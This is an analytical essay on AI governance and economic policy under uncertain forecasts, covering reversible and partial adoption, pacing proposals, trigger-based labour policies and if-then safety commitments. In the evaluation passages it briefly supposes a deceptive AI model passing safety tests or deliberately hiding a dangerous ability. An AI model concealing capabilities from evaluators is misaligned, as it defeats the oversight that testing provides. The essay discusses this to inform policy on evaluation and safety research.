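To put invented numbers into his model, suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30 per cent chance that it also does damage of 5 in each. The second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If everyone adopts AI at once, they know by the end of the first period whether it is harmful.

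- In the first period, the expected result is 1 − (0.3 × 5) = −0.5.
- If AI proves harmless, people keep using it, which is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.63.
- If it proves harmful and they can stop, the second period is worth nothing, and the total is 0.63 − 0.5 = +0.13.
- If it proves harmful and they cannot stop, they lose another 4, which costs 0.9 × 0.3 × 4 = 1.08. The total is 0.13 − 1.08 = −0.95.

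The technology and the risk are the same in both cases, but full adoption is worthwhile only if people can reverse it. Reversible adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below (1 + 0.9) / (5 + 0.9), or 32 per cent. For irreversible adoption, the limit is 1/5, or 20 per cent. The January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator of the first formula, which would raise that limit to 46 per cent, but this is inconsistent with the payoffs, because even reversible adoption makes a loss at a 40 per cent chance of harm.

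Partial adoption can be worthwhile even when nobody can reverse it. In this example, with a 20 per cent chance of harm, irreversible adoption by everyone is worth zero, the same as no adoption. If half the economy adopts AI first as a trial, the total is worth 0.18, because there is an even chance of discovering any harm before the other half is exposed to it. The trial is worthwhile until the chance of harm reaches about 23 per cent.

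The table shows how the prospect of learning should change adoption in the first period. An optimist here is someone who would adopt AI given today's odds, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How people learn of the harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| By testing it in a lab | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists do not change |

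Gans (2025) keeps the main conclusion in the published version: if learning requires use, that is generally a reason to speed adoption up.

Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985. An oil company can find out whether there is oil under the seabed only by drilling, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling any trees. They thought that most environmental questions were like the plants, and that whether waiting is worthwhile depends on whether people have to develop the land to learn about it and, if so, how much. For example, drilling one exploratory well may reveal nearly as much as developing the whole oil field.

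AI raises questions of both kinds. Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a model gives useful help to someone who wants to make a virus, but they cannot easily find out what ten years of chatbots will do to education. Gans points out that a chatbot may discourage pupils at first by making exams easier to cheat in, and later give them personal tuition they could not otherwise have had. A short trial might detect only the first effect.

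Even when people have to use AI to learn about its effects, they seldom have to adopt it fully. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) accepts that AI's consequences may be hard to reverse and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a two-stage process. The regulator first decides whether a system can go straight to the public or needs a limited trial, and after a trial either releases the system or withdraws it. They find that a tax on harm would work less well, because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator cannot see what each of them believes.

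### A limit on speed

People can also learn both by expanding a technology's use and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a company that learns about its technology's dangers in both ways but cannot reverse an expansion. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more if things go well or suffers less if they go badly.

They find that the best rule caps how much the technology can expand in each period, with the regulator tightening or loosening the cap as news comes in. For example, a regulator might let a company double the number of businesses using its AI agent every three months, and lower the limit if reports of harm increase.

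The regulator can set the limit from its own information and let the company go slower, even though the company probably knows more. This works because a company more willing than society to take risks would go slower than the limit only for reasons that would persuade society to slow down too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows. This is also the only rule with that guarantee that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later, which matters because companies plan around rules they expect to change.

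The model has only one company. A company with rivals might go as fast as the law allows despite bad news, for fear of being overtaken. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limit should be and how anyone would enforce it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the best-known call for a pause came too early. In that call, a 2023 open letter, the signatories asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More powerful systems have since appeared without causing significant harm, and Koh and Sanguanmoo note that people have learned a great deal from building them. This is a fair point about learning, but the good outcome is weak evidence that the risk was small. Even if those systems had carried a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the pause would still have looked unnecessary 95 times out of 100.

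### Proposals to pace AI development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed another open letter. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes four ways in which the United States could begin on its own:

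- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 per cent for customers and 25 per cent for safety research that companies have to publish;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old to do AI research;
- a limit on the risk that each company may run, such as a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe a month, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

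The rule about older models suits a government that does not know which forecast to believe. It does little harm if AI improves slowly, because a nine-month-old model is then nearly as good as a new one, but it slows progress a great deal if AI improves very fast. The AI Futures Project suggests that people who doubt the faster forecasts might accept the rule for this reason.

The group prefers the limit on risk, if assessors can apply it well. Assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance, since nobody can learn from an irreversible failure. But the group's example limit, 1 per cent a month, is high. If three companies each ran that risk, the chance of catastrophe would pass 40 per cent in 17 months. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The group admits that its example is enormously high by comparison, and says that even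 1 per cent may be hard to achieve when AI is changing so fast.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that no single company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules. Having governments set the rules would not settle whether slowing down makes AI safer.

Gan examines that question using the regulator described earlier, who promises to keep the monthly risk below a ceiling and the delay within a year. Gan assumes that with a company's usual effort, a month of safety research removes 8.3 per cent of the danger from every later model. Nobody has measured this effect. Gan chose the figure so that a year's pause would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75 to 40 per cent, the AI Futures Project's illustrative numbers.

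If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as that, no policy lets a company keep both promises. If it is at least 69 per cent as productive, a company can keep both by spending a year on safety research alone and then developing AI at the original pace. Between the two figures, Gan cannot say whether any policy would let a company do so.

In this scenario, the company can accept the delay because its computing power doubles every six months. After a year, it can repeat its original research programme with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research.

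Better evidence about safety research would greatly reduce what customers lose under the promises. A regulator who could rule out productivity below Gan's full figure would need only 7.5 months of safety research first. Customers would then lose 4.1 per cent of the value of five years of AI services, instead of the 13 per cent they lose if productivity may be as low as 69 per cent. But most of the loss comes early. Over the first two years, customers would lose about half the value even with the better evidence, and all of it without.

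If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can raise the chance of catastrophe, because companies run dangerous models for longer. In that case, minimum shares of computing power raise the chance by 5.4 percentage points, and a rule about older models raises it by 16.8.

Gan and the AI Futures Project also differ over when to slow down. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when the risk is highest and more capable AI can help with the research. In Gan's main scenario, a year's pause works best at the very beginning, when it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies, the best pause begins in about the ninth month. Even then, waiting gains little, because the later pause leaves a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with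 30 per cent for an immediate one.

Holding off too long risks a much greater loss. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three of the 18 months. In the main scenario, a pause that begins after month 16 or 17 adds more danger than it removes, because a highly dangerous model stays in operation while researchers learn. These dates depend on guesses about how quickly danger grows, but a government that waits for obvious danger could still miss the time when a pause would have helped.

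### Where people can respond in real time

Cochrane's plan to deal with problems as they appear works in Gans's reversible case, where people discover the harm by using AI, suffer only tolerable losses in the meantime, and can then stop. Faulty tools usually meet these conditions if somebody keeps records. A hospital that finds its sepsis tool is missing most cases can switch it off and go back to its old methods.

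Even then, the response has to be faster than the harm. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He writes that within four years, AI went from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at leading AI companies. If a new kind of fraud doubles every four months and a law against it takes two years, the fraud will be 64 times as large by the time the law takes effect. Banks can respond sooner, so reacting in real time is more realistic for them than for a legislature.

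Job displacement partly meets the conditions. No laboratory test can show how many beginners a bank will stop hiring, so a pause in AI development would teach little about displacement. Governments have to learn about it by watching what employers do. Governments can pay compensation late, but a young worker who misses the first years of a career cannot get them back.

Education is a harder case, because schools can discover a chatbot's harms only by using it, and they may then find it difficult to go back. Partial adoption may be a sensible approach. If some schools adopt the chatbot and others wait, officials can compare their pupils, and some teachers will still know how to teach without it.

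For misuse, a lot depends on how a company releases its model. The company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers needed to run the model), nobody can recall the copies. In the two-period example above, this is the difference between +0.13 and −0.95. A company can therefore offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later if no serious misuse comes to light. It can also test beforehand how much the model would help an attacker.

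Reacting in real time is a poor plan for an engineered pandemic or an AI that people can no longer control. If the damage in the two-period example were 500 instead of 5, full adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 0.4 per cent, even with the option to stop afterwards. The most people can gain from learning is the next period's benefit, worth 0.9, while the expected loss from learning this way grows with the damage. Gans is mainly concerned with lesser harms, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

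For these dangers, people have to learn from laboratory tests and safety research before the harm occurs, though a deceptive AI could pass the tests. A delay would achieve little unless companies used it for research. In Gan's scenario, a company that gives all its computing power to customers during a pause learns at half its usual speed, while one that moves its research computing to safety learns at more than twice that speed.

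## Policies that hold up under different forecasts

A minister who cannot tell which forecast is right can still look for policies worth having under most of them. Economists call such policies robust. They are hardest to justify if AI's economic effects turn out smaller than expected, because money spent preparing for them may then look wasted.

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) examines four scenarios for the American federal budget over 30 years. In the mildest, total factor productivity grows half a percentage point a year faster than official projections, and everyone's income rises in proportion. In the most disruptive, it grows one point faster, the number of workers falls by 6 per cent, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The three economists do not assign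 probabilities to the scenarios because they consider that too difficult.

If Congress waits, it can aim its response at the harms that appear. But Congress did much of its thinking about the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports, after the damage had become entrenched. In the most disruptive scenario, waiting could also rule out some policies permanently, because owners of capital would gain political influence along with income.

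Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could start small. It could revive a modest version of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which supported and retrained Americans who lost their jobs to foreign competition, or set up a public fund that buys a few shares. Expanding a working programme is quicker than creating one. They did not calculate what starting small would cost if AI has less economic effect than expected, but they think the cost might be small, because trade and technology will displace workers anyway. That reasoning is stronger for TAA than for the fund, because share prices could then fall, and a government that had borrowed to buy shares would lose money.

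### Lists for every scenario

Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) groups nine policy ideas from outside experts by how much disruption would justify them:

- in nearly all scenarios, subsidies for employers who train workers, tax relief for training, closing corporate tax loopholes, and faster permits for data centres and power lines;
- if many workers lose wages or jobs, a version of TAA for people displaced by AI, and taxes on computing power or on the text that AI models generate;
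- if change is fast and job losses are dramatic, national investment funds with stakes in AI, value-added taxes, and a low tax on business wealth.

Faster permits do not belong with the other policies in the first group. If AI turns out to be less useful than expected, the country may have built data centres it does not need, and if loss of control is a serious danger, more computing power may hasten it. Anthropic would also benefit directly from faster permits. The policies on the list are meant to suit "nearly all scenarios" for the labour market, which is a narrower test than suiting nearly all scenarios for AI.

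In a later framework, Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to the unemployment rate, with one set for about 5 per cent, another for about 10 per cent and a third for rates above any historical peak. In 2025, the company proposed public stakes in AI for the fastest scenarios, but the 2026 framework would give Americans investment accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies, while unemployment is still normal. The accounts would start early because savings take time to grow. At a return of 5 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,630 in ten. The owners would still have ordinary savings if AI affects the economy less than expected, but if it soon displaces them from work, the accounts will be far too small to live on, as Anthropic concedes.

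The evidence for the other early measures is uneven. American research suggests that wage insurance pays for itself, because recipients return to work sooner, claim less unemployment benefit and pay more tax. Studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. General government retraining programmes have a mixed record, but short courses linked to particular employers have raised incomes significantly.

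Some measures that suit a temporary shock could do harm if the shock is permanent. A tax credit for companies that keep their staff helps if demand for workers recovers, but otherwise it ties people's income more closely to jobs that are disappearing. Anthropic therefore expects to phase out some of its early measures if disruption becomes severe. A minister who wants a robust policy has to consider both how large the disruption will be and how long it will last.

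The Anthropic proposals that hold up best under different forecasts are better statistics on AI and jobs, a small government unit to interpret them, and computer systems that can pay unemployment benefits quickly. During the pandemic, many American states took months to set up emergency extensions of these benefits and made billions of dollars of improper payments. Better systems would be useful in the next recession, whatever causes it. Governments can also rehearse for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws lessons from 26 policy games in which participants faced severe economic disruption from AI. Such games can reveal what participants think officials would need before a crisis begins, but not how likely a crisis is.

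### Durable and affordable

In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies on four counts: people's agency and democratic power, their welfare and resilience, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. They wrote the essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind. The institute publishes such essays to start discussion, and they don't represent Google's official view.

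A policy can suit many futures and still be unaffordable today, so it makes sense to judge durability and feasibility separately. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, is an example. Dynan and colleagues estimate that giving each American $15,000 a year would cost more than $5 trillion annually, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

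*Economic Policy for AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, compares 24 policies in situations ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends a "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax, under which people who earn less than a set amount receive money instead of paying tax. For example, if the government paid half the difference between a person's earnings and £20,000, someone with no earnings would receive £10,000 and someone who earned £10,000 would receive £5,000.

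Spending on a negative income tax would rise with the number of people AI displaces, without a new law. This is a good reason to expect the policy to be durable, though it would cost a lot even without AI because many people already earn little. The paper's ranking deserves less weight. It comes from an automated method with several software agents, so it is a structured judgement about the policies, not a measurement of their results.

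### When wages are no longer the main income

A policy can also fail because AI does far more than expected. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares three stages. In the first, AI is only a tool. In the second, it fully automates some essential tasks, and in the third, it automates every essential task. In the paper's model, production needs physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and thinking, which either people or AI can do.

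As long as AI remains a tool, human work stays essential and workers keep a stable share of national income. Once AI can do every task, thinking becomes plentiful but the machines that run AI are scarce, so almost all income goes to their owners. In the United States, ownership is much more unequal than income. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, income before redistribution scores 0.42, wealth 0.75 and ownership of public company shares more than 0.9.

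Growiec and his colleagues conclude that in the final stage, only policies that target capital ownership or capital income would reduce inequality for long. They favour giving everyone capital, or paying a UBI out of taxes on capital. Their model shows the direction of change but not its size. A wage tax raises less revenue as workers' share of income falls. If workers receive 60 per cent of national income, a 25 per cent tax on wages raises 15 per cent of GDP. If their share falls to 10 per cent, the same tax raises only 2.5 per cent.

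A payment funded from capital income would grow as wages shrank. Suppose the United States put an extra 5 per cent tax on capital income and shared the proceeds equally. Each person would receive about $1,800 a year if 40 per cent of national income went to capital, and about $4,100 if 90 per cent did, even with no economic growth. The Digitalist Papers' *Resilient by Design* similarly proposes a small universal payment funded by a tax on the digital sector, alongside temporary insurance for workers whom AI displaces.

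These plans have drawbacks under any forecast. Taxes on capital discourage investment, and owners can move their capital abroad. A country that buys its AI from foreign companies also has less AI income to tax. Growiec and colleagues point out that income going to foreigners has the same effect on inequality within a country as income going to an AI that nobody controls. They recommend their policies only for a world in which AI's goals match people's, so the plans offer no protection against loss of control.

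### A trigger worked through

A trigger policy takes effect when a stated measure crosses a level that lawmakers agreed on in advance. Dynan and colleagues suggest a form of TAA that starts if unemployment stays high, and public purchases of shares that start if capital's share of income rises too far. With a trigger, lawmakers who disagree about AI's future only have to agree on what to do if the measure crosses that level.

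Here is one possible design. The $700 million figure comes from Mittal and Manning, whose proposal for an AI version of Trade Adjustment Assistance appears in Anthropic's 2025 list. The other figures are invented.

- Measure: the American unemployment rate, averaged over three months.
- Threshold: 6.5 per cent for two quarters in a row.
- Response: help for displaced workers grows from $700 million a year to $7 billion.
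- End: the extra help stops once unemployment has been below 5.5 per cent for a year.

The right threshold depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let p be the probability that AI is displacing workers on a large scale, F the money wasted if the response is unnecessary, and M the net loss if a necessary response does not come. The government should respond when

p > F / (F + M)

If acting on a false alarm wastes $2 billion and failing to act on real displacement by AI costs $8 billion, the government should act once the probability of displacement is above 20 per cent, rather than wait until it is more likely than not.

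Since 1990, American unemployment has met this condition three times: in the early 1990s, after the 2008 financial crisis and during the Covid-19 pandemic. AI caused none of these episodes, but responding to the false alarms would have wasted fairly little money, since it would have helped people who had lost their jobs for other reasons.

The missed alarms are more worrying. In the most disruptive scenario that Dynan and colleagues consider, unemployment rises by only two percentage points, from about 4 per cent to about 6, and the trigger never fires. The official rate does not count many of the people who lose their jobs, because they stop looking for work. The government could add a second measure, such as the share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job, which would fall whether or not displaced workers kept looking.

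Other scenarios show the same weakness. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy up to 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, so the trigger rightly stays off. In its extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and the trigger would almost certainly be met. The "substantial" scenario lies between the two and matches the median answers in the paper's survey of American adults. In it, GDP rises by 8 per cent and employment in cognitive work falls by 4 per cent. Even if every worker did cognitive work and nobody displaced found another job, unemployment would reach only about 8 per cent, so Anthropic's second set of measures, which is for unemployment of about 10 per cent, would not begin.

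The alarm may also come late. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects AI to affect wages before employment, and Reyes's results on uncertainty also suggest this. Anthropic wants governments to watch wages, participation and labour's share of income as well as unemployment. But each extra measure adds a chance of error. If three independent measures each have a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14 per cent. Requiring all three to cross their thresholds makes false alarms rare but increases the chance of missing a real effect.

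A policy trigger that cannot distinguish AI from other causes of job disruption is better suited to helping workers than to taxing firms. Mills (2025), in *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, proposes an index of job disruption that would trigger a tax on corporate equity. If an ordinary recession moved the index, the tax would fall on companies when many were already struggling.

### What legislators have in front of them

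Legislation has so far gone furthest on measurement. In November 2025, US senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Department of Labor every quarter how many workers they had laid off, how many positions they had left unfilled and how many workers they had retrained because of AI. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in January 2027.

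The bill would be cheap and useful under any growth forecast. However, its data would depend on employers' own accounts of why they cut jobs, and managers already have reasons to blame AI. If a tax on automation later relied on the same data, managers would instead have a reason to hide AI's role. Payroll records are harder to manipulate, but they do not show why jobs were cut.

Congress has already created investment accounts for newborn children, which Anthropic would like to make permanent and extend to adults. Brookings reported in June that elected officials, candidates and scholars were also backing more generous unemployment insurance, taxes on companies' use of AI and public wealth funds. Another Brookings report, *Getting to all-of-the-above*, sorts the options into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Few of the proposals have a budget or a date. Existing programmes can also lapse.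 Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) stop accepting new workers in 2022, so a government that wanted to use it as a model would first have to restart it.

### Evidence before harm

An unemployment trigger responds to harm that has already begun, so a similar trigger would not work for an engineered pandemic or an AI that nobody can control. The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe, between acting too early and waiting for proof, is hardest for these risks.

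Policies that produce evidence can ease the dilemma. "Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy" (Bommasani et al., 2025) argues that scientific understanding should guide AI policy and that policy should help generate evidence. It recommends that governments encourage testing before release, require large AI companies to disclose more about safety, and protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith.

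"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against setting too high a standard of proof for regulation. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own products, and familiar harms are easier to document than new ones. If regulators act only on what researchers have already proved, they will tend to neglect the risks that are hardest to study.

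The two papers differ more in emphasis than in what they recommend doing next. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals that would help people find and study risks, including model registration, independent assessments, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Bommasani and colleagues want much of the same. The harder disagreement is about restrictions, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough to justify them, and neither paper gives a numerical threshold.

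An if-then commitment, as Holden Karnofsky (2024) describes it in "If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction", commits a developer in advance to having certain protections in place if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, and to delaying the model if they are not ready. For example, a company might promise that if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, it would not release the model without safeguards against that use and security strong enough to keep thieves from copying it.

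Some commitments take effect only if tests show that a model has certain capabilities. If AI advances too little to meet that condition, the company pays only for the tests, so people with very different expectations of AI can agree to such a commitment. It also doesn't depend on growth or on how many firms have bought the model, because the tests measure only what the model can do.

The formula for the unemployment trigger applies here too, but with a much larger M. Suppose a false alarm costs $5 billion in delayed products and missing a real danger causes an expected loss of $500 billion. The company should act once the probability that the model is dangerous passes about 1 per cent. Anthropic used roughly this logic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It had not established that the model needed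 these protections, but it could not rule that out.

These commitments have serious weaknesses. A company that writes its own promise can rewrite it, and may be tempted to do so when a rival is about to overtake it. The company also chooses the tests, and testers who don't try hard enough may miss an ability the model has. A deceptive model could also hide the ability deliberately. Even if the tests find it, the company may have no adequate response, because nobody yet knows which protections would be enough for a system much more capable than the people who oversee it. A law could keep companies from rewriting their promises, and outside testers could solve part of the testing problem, but detecting deliberate concealment and finding adequate protections need research.

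### Do small first steps stay small?

Critics such as Cochrane suspect that modest rules lead to burdensome ones, and statements by proponents of modest rules give that suspicion some support. Amodei writes that safety advocates, including his company, Anthropic, have concentrated on steps that keep options open, such as transparency laws, export controls on chips and data about AI's effects on labour. He adds that "these are not enough". Anthropic's companion framework for advanced AI starts with transparency and independent evaluation and extends to giving government the power to block dangerous deployments.

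A reporting duty can be a step towards heavier regulation, but each further step needs its own justification, and the reported information can weaken the case for that step as well as strengthen it. Lawmakers can also give a rule an expiry date, so that its supporters have to defend it again. However, a programme with an expiry date can end shortly before people need it.

Another objection comes from *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, which argues that redistribution schemes drawn up by AI companies "cannot work", because the people affected usually win social contracts from the powerful rather than receive them as gifts, and because nobody yet knows what an economy with AGI would look like. This is a better argument against settling the details of a UBI now than against repairing the unemployment system, because the government will still need to be able to deliver payments on time if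 the public later demands something more ambitious.

AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) treats the rival forecasts as possible stages of one transition, with gradual change first and mass displacement later. If that is right, governments should be able to move from one set of policies to the next. But AI might stay at the first stage for decades, and a government committed to the whole sequence would then be preparing for mass displacement that never came.

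### Which forecast each policy needs

The table shows how far the case for each policy depends on what AI does to growth.

| Policy | Growth forecast it needs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tax cuts or borrowing based on an expected AI boom | High | Without the boom, the debt remains |
| A UBI large enough to live on | High | The cost is close to most of today's federal budget |
| Holding back AI because its gains are small | Low | The loss from delay rises with the gains |
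| Broad taxes on software and equipment | Low | They also discourage useful investment |
| Better data and faster unemployment payments | Neither | They help in any recession |
| Wage insurance and help for displaced workers | Neither | Trade and other technologies also displace people |
| Safety tests, incident reports and if-then commitments | Neither | They depend on what models can do |

Even a forecast of high growth is a weak reason to spend the expected fiscal gains early. In the mildest scenario in Dynan and colleagues, faster growth leaves federal debt 39 percentage points of GDP lower after 30 years than in official projections, which show it rising from 101 to 175 per cent. But 30 of those 39 points arise because government spending does not keep up with the economy. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise with prices, not wages. If politicians kept public spending at its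 usual share of GDP, as they mostly have in the past, much of the improvement would disappear.

The policies in the "neither" rows can still depend on other forecasts. Wage insurance is worth less if most displaced workers never find another job, and safety tests are worth less if AI never becomes capable of much harm. Chip export controls, which Amodei counts among the steps that keep options open, are harder to classify. Their value depends on how dangerous AI becomes and on who would build it without the controls, but chip makers lose sales even if AI falls short of expectations.
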